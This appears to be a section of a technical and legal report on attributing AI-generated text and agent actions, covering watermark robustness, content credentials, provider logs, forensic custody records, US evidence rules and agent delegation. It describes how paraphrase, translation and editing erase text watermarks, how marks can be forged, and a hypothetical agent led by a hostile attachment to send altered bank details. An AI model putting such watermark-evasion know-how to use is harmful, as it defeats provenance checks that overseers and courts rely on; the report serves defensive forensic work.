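Fan points out that a label in a file's metadata can stay in place while somebody rewrites the text. Fan's example is the labels that Chinese rules require, which include the provider's name or code and a content number. A C2PA manifest can stay in the file too, but its hard binding no longer matches the bytes, so the checking software reports a failure. The failure is better for custody, because a label that still looked valid on a rewritten letter would attribute somebody else's words to the provider.

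### How a soft binding recovers a lost manifest

Recovery works only if the signer stored a copy of the manifest in an online repository as well as in the file. The checking software either reads an identifier from the screenshot's watermark or computes a fingerprint of the picture. It then searches the repository for a manifest with a matching entry and shows the examiner the original's credential.

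The screenshot will still fail the hard binding, so the examiner has to compare it with the original. Fingerprints are especially risky for business letters because they ignore small differences by design, and two letters from the same template may differ only in the name and account number. The repository could then return the wrong letter's manifest. An identifier in a watermark avoids that mix-up if it survives.

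Plain text has too little room for such an identifier. Numbering a billion outputs takes 30 bits. In the simple design that gave each bit its own group of tokens, a 400-token text would have about 13 tokens per bit, and the detector would read all 30 bits correctly in only about one message in 2,400. For text, the practical equivalent of a soft binding is searching the provider's log.

### How much editing a text watermark survives

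OpenAI has published detection rates for its textGrain watermark on passages of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). According to Fan, the detector found the watermark in 92% of unedited passages, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after synonyms replaced 25%. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection figures use a target false-positive rate of 1%. The 92% rate for unedited text is slightly below the 95% OpenAI gives for psychology texts of the same length, so the editing test probably used different texts.

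Replacing 25% of the words in the bank message means changing about 75 of them, which an editor making heavy revisions could do without thinking about watermarks. After that much editing, a negative result is nearly worthless, because the detector returns one for 83% of marked texts and 99% of unmarked ones. Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, told Fan that the mark mainly guards against people who paste AI text without changing it.

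The loss is so steep because each token's mark usually depends on the few tokens before it, so one replacement can damage several marks. As an illustration, suppose each token's signal depends on itself and the four tokens before it, and an editor replaces 25% of the tokens, each independently of the others. A token's signal survives only if all five remain:

$$0.75^5 \approx 0.237, \qquad 4.0 \times 0.237 \approx 0.95$$

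A message that scored $z = 4.0$ before editing would then score about 0.95 on average, a score that unmarked text reaches about 17% of the time.

The same reasoning gives a rough check on OpenAI's results. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that every passage starts with the same strength, and that 92% of unedited passages pass the 1% threshold.

| Tokens each signal depends on | Detected after 10% replaced | Detected after 25% replaced |
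|---|---|---|
| 1 (a fixed word list) | 85% | 68% |
| 2 | 76% | 41% |
| 3 | 65% | 23% |
| 4 | 55% | 13% |
| 5 | 45% | 7% |
| OpenAI's measurement | 66% | 17% |

The measurements are closest to the rows for three and four tokens. This is weak evidence about textGrain's design, because real passages differ in strength and one word can span several tokens. But it suggests that broken neighbourhoods are enough to explain most of the loss.

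The pattern of edits matters as much as their number. If the 100 replaced tokens instead formed one continuous block, the damage would reach only those tokens and the next four. About 74% of the signal would remain, for a $z$ of nearly 3.0.

### Why older tests look more encouraging

Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who proposed the green-list scheme, found that after strong human paraphrase their detector needed 800 tokens on average to find the mark at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a far stricter limit than OpenAI's 1%. If textGrain's score grows with the square root of the length, as $z$ does, then after synonyms had replaced 25% of the words, a detector would need about 3,900 tokens to find textGrain's mark half the time at the stricter limit.

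Several differences probably contribute to that gap. People who paraphrase tend to leave phrases and sometimes longer fragments intact, so their edits resemble the continuous block more than the scattered synonyms. The green-list scheme also changes the model's probabilities and can influence token choice more strongly than textGrain, which limits how much randomness the key may remove. Finally, an average number of tokens until detection applies to a reader who can keep reading until the evidence is sufficient, but the supplier has only 400 tokens.

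Some recent results also look better than they are because they are reported as AUC, the probability that a marked text outscores a human one. *ByteMark* (2026) tested several schemes after randomly deleting 15% of the words, and the AUC stayed above 0.95 for four of them, including SynthID-Text. But *ByteMark* cautions that a high AUC does not imply a high detection rate at a threshold set on clean text. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to detecting only half the marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the same assumption, OpenAI's 17% would look much less alarming if reported as an AUC of about 0.83.

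*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports the other extreme, with paraphrase reducing detection to zero for two schemes. Their detection rates were only 30% and 17% on unedited text, so the signal was unusually weak to begin with and the results are a poor guide to a well-configured service. The paper also cites an independent test from 2025 in which SynthID-Text's detection rate fell to about 50% after paraphrase and 23% after translation. *Watermarks Without Verification* similarly finds that the published method largely survives light edits but loses much of its signal to paraphrase and translation. Nobody outside Google or Anthropic has been able to confirm how their deployed versions compare. A GitHub tool that supposedly removes Claude's watermark gathered more than 10,000 stars within a week of Anthropic's announcement, with no published evidence that it worked.

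Better detectors could recover part of the loss. *ByteMark* suggests searching for the stretch of text with the strongest signal instead of scoring the whole document, which helps when a marked paragraph sits inside a long human text. The examiner has to set a new threshold for that search, because checking many stretches makes a false match more likely. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a test that works without knowing how much of the text somebody edited. They also prove that, when a fixed share of tokens survives, the miss rate of textGrain's standard detector falls more slowly with text length than that of the best possible test.

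They also prove a limit that no detector can beat. In a 10,000-token text where the model chose something other than its most likely token about 10% of the time, detecting textGrain requires roughly 10% of positions to keep their mark. For Aaronson's scheme, the threshold is about 3%. These are order-of-magnitude estimates from a theorem about very long texts, but they imply that predictable text, which starts with little signal, also tolerates less editing.

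### Can any watermark survive unlimited rewriting?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, no watermark can survive repeated rewriting. First, the rewriter can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the original prompt. Second, the rewriter can make small changes that often preserve quality, and a manageable number of these changes can lead from the original to practically any other good answer. The final text is then close to a random pick from all the good answers, so a detector flags it about as often as it flags unmarked text. The theorem covers schemes with secret keys, and the rewriter needs neither the key nor a model as capable as the one that wrote the text.

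The second assumption fits an essay on a general theme better than it fits the bank message. An essay on friendship can be written well in countless ways, but a message that must confirm one order, mention one late delivery and give one account number has far fewer good versions, and a series of small changes may not connect them all. This barely helps the examiner, because a message with few good versions also carried little signal before it was edited.

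Robustness guarantees are still possible when changes to the text are limited. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* describes Unigram-Watermark, which uses one fixed green list instead of drawing a new one from the preceding tokens. Each replaced token then damages only its own signal, so replacing 25% of the tokens lowers a $z$ of 4.0 to about 3.0 instead of 0.95. The proof of robustness predates the impossibility theorem and does not contradict it, because the theorem sets no limit on how much the text may change.

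In a semantic watermark, the words favored under the key depend on the meaning of the text, so replacing a word with a synonym leaves the pattern mostly in place. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) found that its scheme, DEW, detected more texts than rival schemes after translation into German and French. After paraphrase, at a false-positive rate of 1%, one rival ranked first when the threshold was set using human texts, and a different rival ranked first when it was set using unmarked text from the same model. DEW's detection rate fell as the share of edited words rose.

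A mark that depended only on meaning would survive every faithful rewriting, but it would also appear in any message a human wrote with the same meaning. Some of the signal therefore has to come from wording that a rewriter is free to change. Better engineering may well let a mark survive more editing, but it seems unlikely to remove this conflict.

### Marks that blame the wrong model

A forged watermark is worse for custody than a lost one. Losing the watermark leaves the output's origin unknown, but a forged one indicates the wrong origin and gives an examiner a reason to stop looking.

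Resistance to forgery trades off against resistance to editing. A fixed green list is robust to editing because the same words are always green, but this also makes it easier to reverse-engineer, as *Watermarks Without Verification* notes. Lists that change with the preceding tokens are harder to imitate but easier to break by editing. Sander and colleagues pair a public key with a private one to limit how much publishing a key helps forgers. Genuine text should score well on both keys, while text made to fit the public key should score like ordinary text on the private one. Their scheme can combine more than two keys, such as one for each outside checker, but with four keys the signal for each key is half as strong as with one.

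Even a mark that nobody can imitate from scratch can end up on a false statement. Suppose a thief takes a genuine watermarked message and changes only the account number, which is ten tokens long. With the five-token dependence used above, at least 96.5% of the signal survives, and $z$ falls from 4.0 to no less than 3.86. The detector correctly reports that a marked model wrote the text, but the thief wrote the account number. A digital signature would fail because it covers the exact bytes. Signed receipts and credentials are preferable for custody mainly because a signature resists imitation and reveals small changes, although it also fails after harmless ones.

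Honest people can also produce a misleading watermark. If a clerk asks a watermarked assistant to rephrase a message that another company's model wrote, the rewrite may erase the first model's watermark and add the assistant's. The detector is again correct that the assistant chose the words, but someone tracing the bank instruction will look in the wrong company's logs. This should happen more often as more services add watermarks to comply with the AI Act.

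Chance matches add to the problem, for images as well as text. Dao and colleagues found that Stable Signature, a watermark for AI-generated images, can also exceed its advertised false-positive rate by a wide margin, such as on screenshots of web pages. A screenshot of a letter looks more like a web page than a photograph, so an examiner should be wary of an image detector tested only on photographs. Unmarked text can also trigger false alarms after paraphrase. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, a SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184 automatically paraphrased human texts (5.4%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 9.7%).

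### Searching the provider's log

Editing a circulating copy of an output doesn't change the provider's log entry for it. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed that providers store their outputs and search them for texts similar in meaning to the one being checked. In a test on a database of 15 million outputs from one model, the search found 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs, depending on the setting, while wrongly matching 1% of human texts. At the same false-positive rate, paraphrasing cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, which looks for statistical signs of machine writing and needs no watermark, from 70.3% to 4.6%.

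Those results come from a modest database and a single round of paraphrase. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found that repeated paraphrasing weakens retrieval as well. A larger log also contains more texts that resemble a given message by coincidence. A big provider's log may hold thousands of notes that confirm an order and apologise for a late delivery, and a search by meaning would return many of them.

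Anyone who wants the money from the bank message has to keep the account number, however much they reword the rest. The number carries almost no watermark signal, but it makes the provider's log much easier to search. An exact search could find every reply that contained the number and, if the provider kept the inputs, the document or email that first brought it into the agent's conversation. If a complete log had no trace of the number, somebody must have added it after the reply left the provider, which no watermark could show.

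Storage is affordable but no longer trivial for a service that writes a billion replies a day. A 400-token reply takes up about 1.6 kilobytes, and the search also needs a list of 768 numbers that represents the reply's meaning, which takes up another 3 kilobytes. If every reply is that long, the total is about 4.7 terabytes a day, or 1.7 petabytes a year, before any inputs.

**Access** is a harder problem. The provider runs the search, and in the purchasing case the provider is a party to the dispute, so how far a "no match" report can be trusted depends on the evidence that the log is complete. The supplier also has to know which provider to ask. A watermark or a judgement of style can help identify the provider, even when it is too weak to serve as proof.

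The most serious drawback is the risk to privacy. A public search tool would let anyone test whether a particular sentence had appeared in somebody else's conversation. The privacy-friendly logs described earlier avoid this by storing only hashes combined with secret random numbers, but those can confirm only exact copies. Finding a paraphrase requires the readable text or a representation of its meaning, and either can expose what a customer wrote. Providers therefore have good reason to delete logs early. A log that could have matched the text however much it was reworded is useless once its retention period ends. If the supplier waits a year, the only remaining evidence may be a faint watermark.

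### What each alteration leaves

The percentages in the table come from OpenAI's test of textGrain and from Krishna, Song and colleagues' test of retrieval, so they are not directly comparable. The last column assumes that the provider kept the output.

| Alteration | Content credential | Text watermark | Signed receipt for the text | Search of the provider's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the words elsewhere | Lost | Survives | Valid if every character is the same | Finds the output |
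| Screenshot | Lost from the file; a soft binding may recover it | Survives in the wording | May be valid after exact transcription | Finds the output after transcription |
| Format conversion | Often lost; a soft binding may recover it | Survives | Valid if the extracted text is identical | Finds the output |
| Upload to a platform | Depends on the platform | Survives if the wording does | Valid if the text is identical | Finds the output |
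| One digit of the account number changed | Hard binding fails | Survives, and can mislead | Fails | Finds the output and exposes the change |
| 10% of words replaced | Hard binding fails | 66% detected at 400 tokens | Fails | Usually finds the output |
| 25% of words replaced | Hard binding fails | 17% detected at 400 tokens | Fails | Usually finds the output |
| Full paraphrase | Hard binding fails, or the credential is lost | Weak; long texts may still show it | Fails | 80–97% found after one round |
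| Translation | Hard binding fails, or the credential is lost | Mostly lost; the translator's mark may replace it | Fails | Needs a search across languages, or an exact detail such as the account number |

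## Preserve, examine and report the evidence to forensic standards

If the supplier complains within days instead of a year, most of the evidence about the bank message still exists. But the three companies holding it suspect one another, and some of it will soon disappear. Forensic standards describe how to gather such evidence so that an opponent can check each step.

The main international guideline, ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), divides the early work into four steps. Identification means searching for possible evidence and documenting it. Collection means taking away the device that holds the data, while acquisition means copying the data and leaving the device in place. Preservation means protecting the material from loss and change. In the purchasing case, the only devices worth collecting are the laptops of any clerks whose passwords a thief may have used. Everything else is on servers that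 the investigator can't take away, so the investigator has to acquire copies.

*SP 800-86*, a forensic guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises ranking data sources by their likely value, how soon the data may vanish and how much effort it takes to collect. The table lists the most urgent sources first.

| Evidence | Holder | How to acquire it | What could destroy it |
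|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the model call | Provider | Export the entry, with any receipt and signed tree head | Automatic deletion, often within 30 days |
| Model version | Provider | Rerun the request now, and have the provider keep the weights and serving software | Retirement of the version, or a software update |
| Agent's configuration | Firm | Export the system prompt, tool definitions, permissions and edit history | The next edit, including one meant to fix the problem |
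| Agent's transcript and order database | Firm | Export with a saved query, including tool results | Clean-up jobs, and updates to the supplier's entry |
| Received message | Supplier | Export the original from the mail server | Deletion by a user or by mailbox policy |

The configuration is easy to lose because a sensible firm will want to correct the agent as soon as it learns of the fraud. The firm should switch the agent off, copy everything, and only then change the prompt.

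The supplier should export the original email, because a forwarded copy loses most of the headers, the technical lines that record a message's route. Many mail servers add a DKIM signature to the headers, which covers the body and some of the other headers. If the signature verifies, the bank paragraph was in the email when it left the firm's mail system, so the supplier did not invent it. The firm publishes the key for checking the signature but may later replace that key, so the examiner should save a dated copy of it.

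Under ISO/IEC 27037, another examiner should be able to repeat the work and get the same result. That is impossible with a live database whose entries keep changing, or with a model that samples its answers. The examiner can still record each query, its time and the hash of the result, and keep every raw answer from a test. SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, accepts the MD5 and SHA-1 hash functions for checking that a copy is intact. Both detect accidental changes well, but people can construct two different files with the same hash, so SHA-256 is safer when the parties suspect each other of tampering.

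### Who must preserve what, and how fast

Suppose the agent sent the message on 9 November 2026 and the supplier complained on the 20th. If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, the entry disappears on 9 December. The firm should write to the provider the same day, giving the account, the request identifier and the time of the call. The letter should ask the provider to suspend deletion of:

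- the full input and output, any hidden reasoning, and the record of which model answered
- the snapshot behind the alias on 9 November, with the hash of its weights
- the serving software, settings and type of graphics processor
- the watermark key and the version of the detector, if the text had a mark.

The provider can easily afford to store the weights, and will worry more about keeping them secret. It can keep the weights and deposit only their hash with a neutral third party, as long as it agrees to run those weights for an examiner later.

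The supplier should suspend email deletion and contact its bank at once. The bank may still be able to stop the payment, and the receiving account's records may identify the thief faster than any analysis of the text.

A preservation letter has limited legal force. In US federal lawsuits, a party must take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic data once it can foresee the case. If it fails to and the data can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell a jury to presume that the lost data were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A provider would probably face no penalty for deleting the log on schedule before it heard of the dispute, so the date of the letter matters.

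US government agencies can go further by requiring a provider covered by the Stored Communications Act to keep existing records for 90 days, and they can extend this by another 90. None of these measures helps if the firm's contract required the provider to retain nothing.

### A sample custody record

For each item, ISO/IEC 27037 requires a record of its identifier, who accessed it, when and where, why anyone took it out, and any unavoidable changes to it. This invented example covers the provider's log entry.

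| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | P-3, log entry and reply for one request |
| Source | Provider's log server, clock 0.4 seconds slow |
| Acquired | 24 November 2026, 14:10 UTC, by the provider's records manager |
| Method | Database export with a saved query, to one file of 96,412 bytes |
| SHA-256 at export | 9c41e7… (full value on file) |
| Changes | Times converted to UTC; original times kept in a second column |

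| Field | Transfer 1 | Transfer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released by | Provider's records manager | Examiner |
| Time of release | 24 November, 14:32 | 27 November, 09:15 |
| Received by | Examiner hired by the firm | Independent laboratory |
| Time of receipt | 24 November, 14:40 | 27 November, 16:50 |
| Route | Encrypted download | Encrypted drive, by courier |
| Purpose | Comparison with the firm's and supplier's copies | Rerun of the request |
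| Hash check | 26 November, matched | 27 November, matched |
| Locked in evidence store | 26 November, 09:30 | 27 November, 17:05 |

The record has a gap of almost 43 hours between the examiner receiving the file at 14:40 on 24 November and locking it away, so the provider could claim that someone edited it in between. The examiner can use the hash to rebut that claim, because the provider's own manager computed it before releasing the file. But the hash cannot show whether anyone read or copied the file, which may matter if the log contains personal data.

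If no one had hashed the file until the examiner did on 26 November, a later match would not show whether the file had changed during those 43 hours. The examiner would then need an earlier copy for comparison, such as the entry still on the provider's server, or a proof that ties the entry to an old tree head in a tamper-evident log. The examiner should also add a signed and dated statement of where the file was, without changing the original entries. If the gap can't be repaired, the examiner has to disclose it in the report. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court noted that gaps normally affect how much weight evidence gets, not whether a court admits it.

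The record also starts 15 days after the message. Nothing in it could reveal a change that the provider made before the export.

### Proving to a US court that a record is genuine

Rule 901(a) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. An employee of the supplier who received the email could testify to that.

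Two provisions in force since 2017 allow a written certificate from a qualified person instead of testimony from a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, such as the provider's log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The certifier usually confirms the copy by comparing hashes, so the custody record above would supply most of what that certificate needs. The opponent must get written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

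Opponents cannot defeat such evidence just by pointing out that forgery is easy. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that excluded a demonstration of how to fake a text message, because nobody had connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. By the same reasoning, the provider would need some sign that someone had tampered with this email.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a draft Rule 901(c) that would formalise this for suspected deepfakes. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which proposes changes to the federal evidence rules. Under the draft, a party alleging that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee is keeping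 the draft in reserve because courts have seen few such disputes. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, according to *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

### Proving that a method is sound

A detector's printout can be authentic and still be unreliable evidence. The certificate under Rule 902(13) shows that the record came from the system, but the opponent can still argue that the system is inaccurate. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction because it lets a party authenticate an item by showing that a process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording mixes authentication with reliability. It also reports a warning that repealing the provision could make simple machine output harder to authenticate.

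When an expert testifies, Rule 702 requires the expert to have used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the facts. Proposed Rule 707 would extend those standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert. It would cover only output equivalent to an expert's opinion, so it would probably not apply to the bank message, which the supplier offers to show what the agent wrote. It probably would apply if the supplier's office manager ran the message through a detector and offered the result as evidence.

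Courts cannot apply the rule yet. The committee published a draft for comment in August 2025 and decided in May 2026 not to advance it. Furman reports that members preferred a revised version that would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, but they did not put that version out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the courts need either draft, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as slowly moving toward shelving the project.

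The draft's explanatory note is still a useful checklist. It directs judges to consider whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have access to it, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Today's text watermark detectors would do poorly on the last two points because their owners decide who may use them.

Validation in circumstances similar to the case matters just as much. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven AI-text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Detectors have improved much since then, but an error rate measured on essays by fluent writers may still not hold for a purchasing clerk writing in a second language.

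In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court case over a family trust, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his damages calculation but could not recall what he had typed or say which sources the answer relied on. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different figures. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can decide whether to admit it. If the prompt and settings had been saved, the expert could at least have shown what he asked.

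The EU's code of practice on marking AI content, by Bontcheva and colleagues, requires participating companies to provide a signed detection result on request, which an investigator can use as an exhibit. The investigator must keep the exact file submitted, because the code requires the service to delete its copy immediately and the hash in the result proves little without the file. The signature shows that the detector returned this result. The result need not include the detector's version, its threshold or its error rate on business email, so the investigator has to ask for those separately.

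### Ontario's proposed rules

Ontario is considering rules that would cover more than the US drafts. According to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026), a committee under Justice Peter Lauwers has submitted them to the province's attorney general. If a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the court could require that party to identify the system, training data, inputs and prompts, and to support the output's validity and reliability. If a court finds that material is AI-generated and nobody disclosed this, it would presume the material inadmissible.

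The supplier would therefore be wise to disclose that an agent probably wrote the bank message, even though it cannot name the model. Disclosing the firm's prompt would be more contentious. Prompts written for a lawsuit may reveal legal strategy, so the draft leaves their disclosure to the judge. But Lauwers points out that the way someone frames a question can distort the answer, so a party that withholds its prompt risks losing the evidence. The agent's system prompt is an ordinary business instruction written before any dispute, so the firm would have a weaker reason to withhold it.

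### What a watermark result is worth

A likelihood ratio tells the court how far a result should shift its view. The court starts with prior odds, based on everything else it knows, and multiplies them:

$$\text{odds after the result} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

One claim is that the bank message carries OpenAI's textGrain mark. Fan reports a 92% detection rate for unedited 400-token passages. If the false-positive rate is 1%, a detection has a likelihood ratio of 92.

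Suppose only 1% of messages like this one have the mark. Out of 10,000 such messages, 100 have it, and the detector flags 92 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 messages. Of the 191 flagged messages, 92 have the mark, so the probability that a flagged message has it is about 48%. If half of all such messages had the mark, that probability would be about 99%.

A failure to detect a mark also has a likelihood ratio. After synonyms replace 25% of the words, the detector finds no mark in 83% of marked texts and 99% of unmarked ones, so the ratio is 0.83/0.99, or about 0.84. That would lower a 50% prior probability that a text is marked only to 46%.

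| Words replaced | Ratio for a detection | Ratio for a miss | 1% prior after a detection | 50% prior after a detection | 50% prior after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 0.08 | 48% | 99% | 7% |
| 10% | 66 | 0.34 | 40% | 99% | 26% |
| 25% | 17 | 0.84 | 15% | 94% | 46% |

The ratios are very sensitive to the assumed false-positive rate of 1%. If the provider's key wrongly flags 2% of ordinary business emails, the ratio for an unedited text drops from 92 to 46, and a prior probability of 1% rises to only 32%.

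Likelihood ratios also depend on the rival claim. A cheaper model from the same family would normally carry the same mark, so the ratio for the firm's complaint is close to 1.

Schnell points out that a detector's "98% AI-generated" might mean the share of sentences that look like AI, a percentile or a rescaled score. Even if it is a true probability, it depends on an assumption about how common AI text is. The examiner should find out what the number measures before reporting it.

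### When two pieces of evidence are not independent

An examiner can multiply two likelihood ratios only if the results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Running the same watermark detector twice on the same text does not meet this condition. If each run gives a likelihood ratio of 92, multiplying them gives 8,464, but the correct ratio is still 92 because the second run adds no evidence.

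Two different detectors can make the same errors. Suppose each one flags 92% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human texts. If stock business phrases cause the false alarms, the second detector might also flag half of the human texts that the first wrongly flags, so both would flag 0.5% of human texts. Even if the two always agreed on AI texts, their joint likelihood ratio would be only 0.92/0.005, or 184.

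Records can also share a source of error. The provider's log, receipt and content credential may all take the model's name from the same field on one server, so a false entry there would appear in all three. Copies of the bank message from three companies are better evidence than one copy that nobody altered the text, but they don't help show which model weights produced it.

The best second source of evidence is one that would fail for a different reason than the first. If the provider's receipt lists the expensive model, an outside laboratory can check this by rerunning the request on the developer's signed weights. A lying provider could fake the receipt but would have trouble faking the laboratory's result. Both sources still depend on the provider if the laboratory uses an input that only the provider saved.

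### Wording the conclusion

Forensic reports often use fixed phrases so that readers do not have to guess how sure the examiner is. A 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes attaches phrases to ranges of the likelihood ratio. This table adapts its ranges and adds a phrase at each end.

| Wording | Evidence required | Example from the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
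| "Consistent with" | The claim and its rival predict the result about equally well | OpenAI's mark, as evidence for one OpenAI model over a cheaper one |
| "Weak support" | Ratio of about 2 to 10 | A style classifier that tells two related models apart two times in three |
| "Moderate support" | Ratio of about 10 to 1,000, with error rates measured on similar text | A textGrain detection in the unedited message, as evidence that it carries OpenAI's mark |
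| "Strong support" | Ratio above 1,000, from a test large enough to measure such rare errors | A rerun that fits the named model, where the cheaper model would fit less than once in 1,000 tries |
| "Established" | Complete custody of the exact output, proof of the model that does not depend on the provider's word, and no unexplained conflict | A reply signed inside an attested server, with an exact rerun by an outside laboratory |

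"Consistent with" causes the most trouble, because many readers take it to mean mild support for a claim. An examiner who uses it should add that the evidence fits the rival claim equally well. An examiner should never use "established" on the strength of a watermark alone. Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, told Fan that a watermark is only a lead for tracing a text's origin.

The examiner should state the strength of the evidence for each claim separately. An examiner might consider it established that the named model returned the 400 tokens, but find only weak support for the claim that a doctored document supplied the account number. For the watermark, the examiner could write: "This result is about 92 times more probable if the message carries OpenAI's mark than if it does not, assuming unedited text and a 1% false-positive rate." The examiner should not write that the message is 99%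 certain to carry the mark, because that figure assumes a prior probability of 50%, and the court should choose the prior.

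## Trace the actions of a deployed AI agent

The bank message was an email, so an examiner had words to test. Many agent actions leave no text. If the purchasing agent had instead changed the bank details in a shared order database, the examiner would have only a new account number. A payment, a deleted file or a commit (a saved change to a program's code) carries no watermark or content credential of its own, and even the code inside a commit holds watermarks poorly. An investigator has to attribute these actions from the records around them.

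Those records cover more than one reply. A single run of the purchasing agent might involve a dozen model calls. The agent's software can send some of them to a cheaper model, or start a sub-agent, which does part of the job and reports back. Emails, attachments and tool results are added to the input during the run, and a clerk may have to approve the last step. There can then be more than one correct answer to which model produced the result, because one model may have summarised an attachment and another written the email. The investigator has to connect the action to an agent, the agent to its model calls, and all of these to a person or company that can be held accountable for the result.

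### Identifiers for agents

Chan and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving each instance, or running copy, of an AI system an identifier. They expect an instance's past incidents to be informative about future agents, which may act on their own for long periods. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), the identifier must at least be unique to the instance, and could also come with certifications or a system card, the developer's description of the system. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes that the identifier link each action to the agent and its user, developer and deployer.

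The hash of a model's weights cannot do this job. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) defines an identifier $i$ as a value that differs between any two agents:

$$i(x_1) \neq i(x_2) \quad \text{for all } x_1 \neq x_2$$

Tracing an action to a specific agent and model requires both a model hash and a unique identifier for the agent. Agents built from the same release share a hash. If a million agents were active and 10,000 of them ran the same release, the hash would only narrow the search to those 10,000. An operator can also change an agent's model while keeping its name and accounts, so the agent's identifier alone does not show which model acted.

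Some substitutes are already in use. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* mentions API keys and OAuth tokens, which let software use an account without its password, and warns that an IP address may not reliably identify an instance. A key identifies an agent only if no other agent uses it. If the purchasing firm ran 20 agents on one key, the provider's log would identify the firm but not which agent acted. The firm could avoid this with almost no effort by giving each agent its own key.

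### Delegation

An identifier does not show that anyone authorised the agent to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) describes a digital authorisation that a user issues to a particular agent. Anyone who deals with the agent can then verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action. The paper compares this to letting a calendar app read your calendar. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes proposals of this kind as extensions of OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use for logins.

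In the purchasing case, the firm's head of purchasing could have signed a delegation that let the agent confirm orders and delivery dates until the end of the year. A supplier could have checked it and seen that it did not cover bank details.

Sub-agents complicate this, because an agent may pass on more authority than it should. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the proposals, describes credentials that prevent this cryptographically. If $P_0$ is the set of permissions in the original grant and $P_k$ the set held $k$ steps further down, then

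$$P_0 \supseteq P_1 \supseteq P_2 \supseteq \dots$$

A sub-agent given permission only to read attachments could never give itself or another agent permission to send email. But a model may choose the original permissions, and the cryptography does not prevent them from being too broad.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Reading a stranger's attachment is normal purchasing work, and so is writing to a supplier about a payment. But if an agent writes to the supplier right after reading the attachment, whoever wrote the attachment may control the payment. Bounded Agents, one of the systems in the survey, tracks a session's history and budget so it can reject prohibited combinations.

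If the purchasing and accounts departments both authorise the same document-reading agent, withdrawing one department's permission may not end its access. Under a scheme called VERA, the agent keeps its access after purchasing withdraws, because the separate delegation through accounts is still valid. To find out on whose authority the agent acted, an investigator needs to know which delegations were in force at the time, just as checking a claim about a model alias requires knowing which snapshot the alias pointed to that day.

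### Signed requests and payments

A website that receives a request often cannot tell whether an agent sent it, let alone whose agent. HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024, lets the sender sign chosen parts of a web request, such as the address, the time and a hash of the content. The signature ties the request to whoever holds the key, but gives no information about the model or what it had read.

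Payment companies go further because they also need proof that the customer agreed. *Provable Authority* describes three industry protocols:

- Google's Agent Payments Protocol expresses the user's authorisation as a signed mandate, tied by a hash to the contents of the transaction, and returns a receipt.
- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, standardises how agents check out.

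*Provable Authority* itself proposes a stricter design that looks up an agent's authority in the same company record that governs human staff. The design also reserves money against a limit before the agent acts. Suppose an agent may spend €6,000 a day and two copies of it each request €4,000 at once. If both copies check the limit before either payment is recorded, both requests pass and the firm spends €8,000. With the reservation, the first request leaves only €2,000, so the second fails. Each approved request gets a credential that works once.

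None of these protocols would have applied to the bank message, because the agent sent an ordinary email and a person at the supplier made the payment.

### Linked traces

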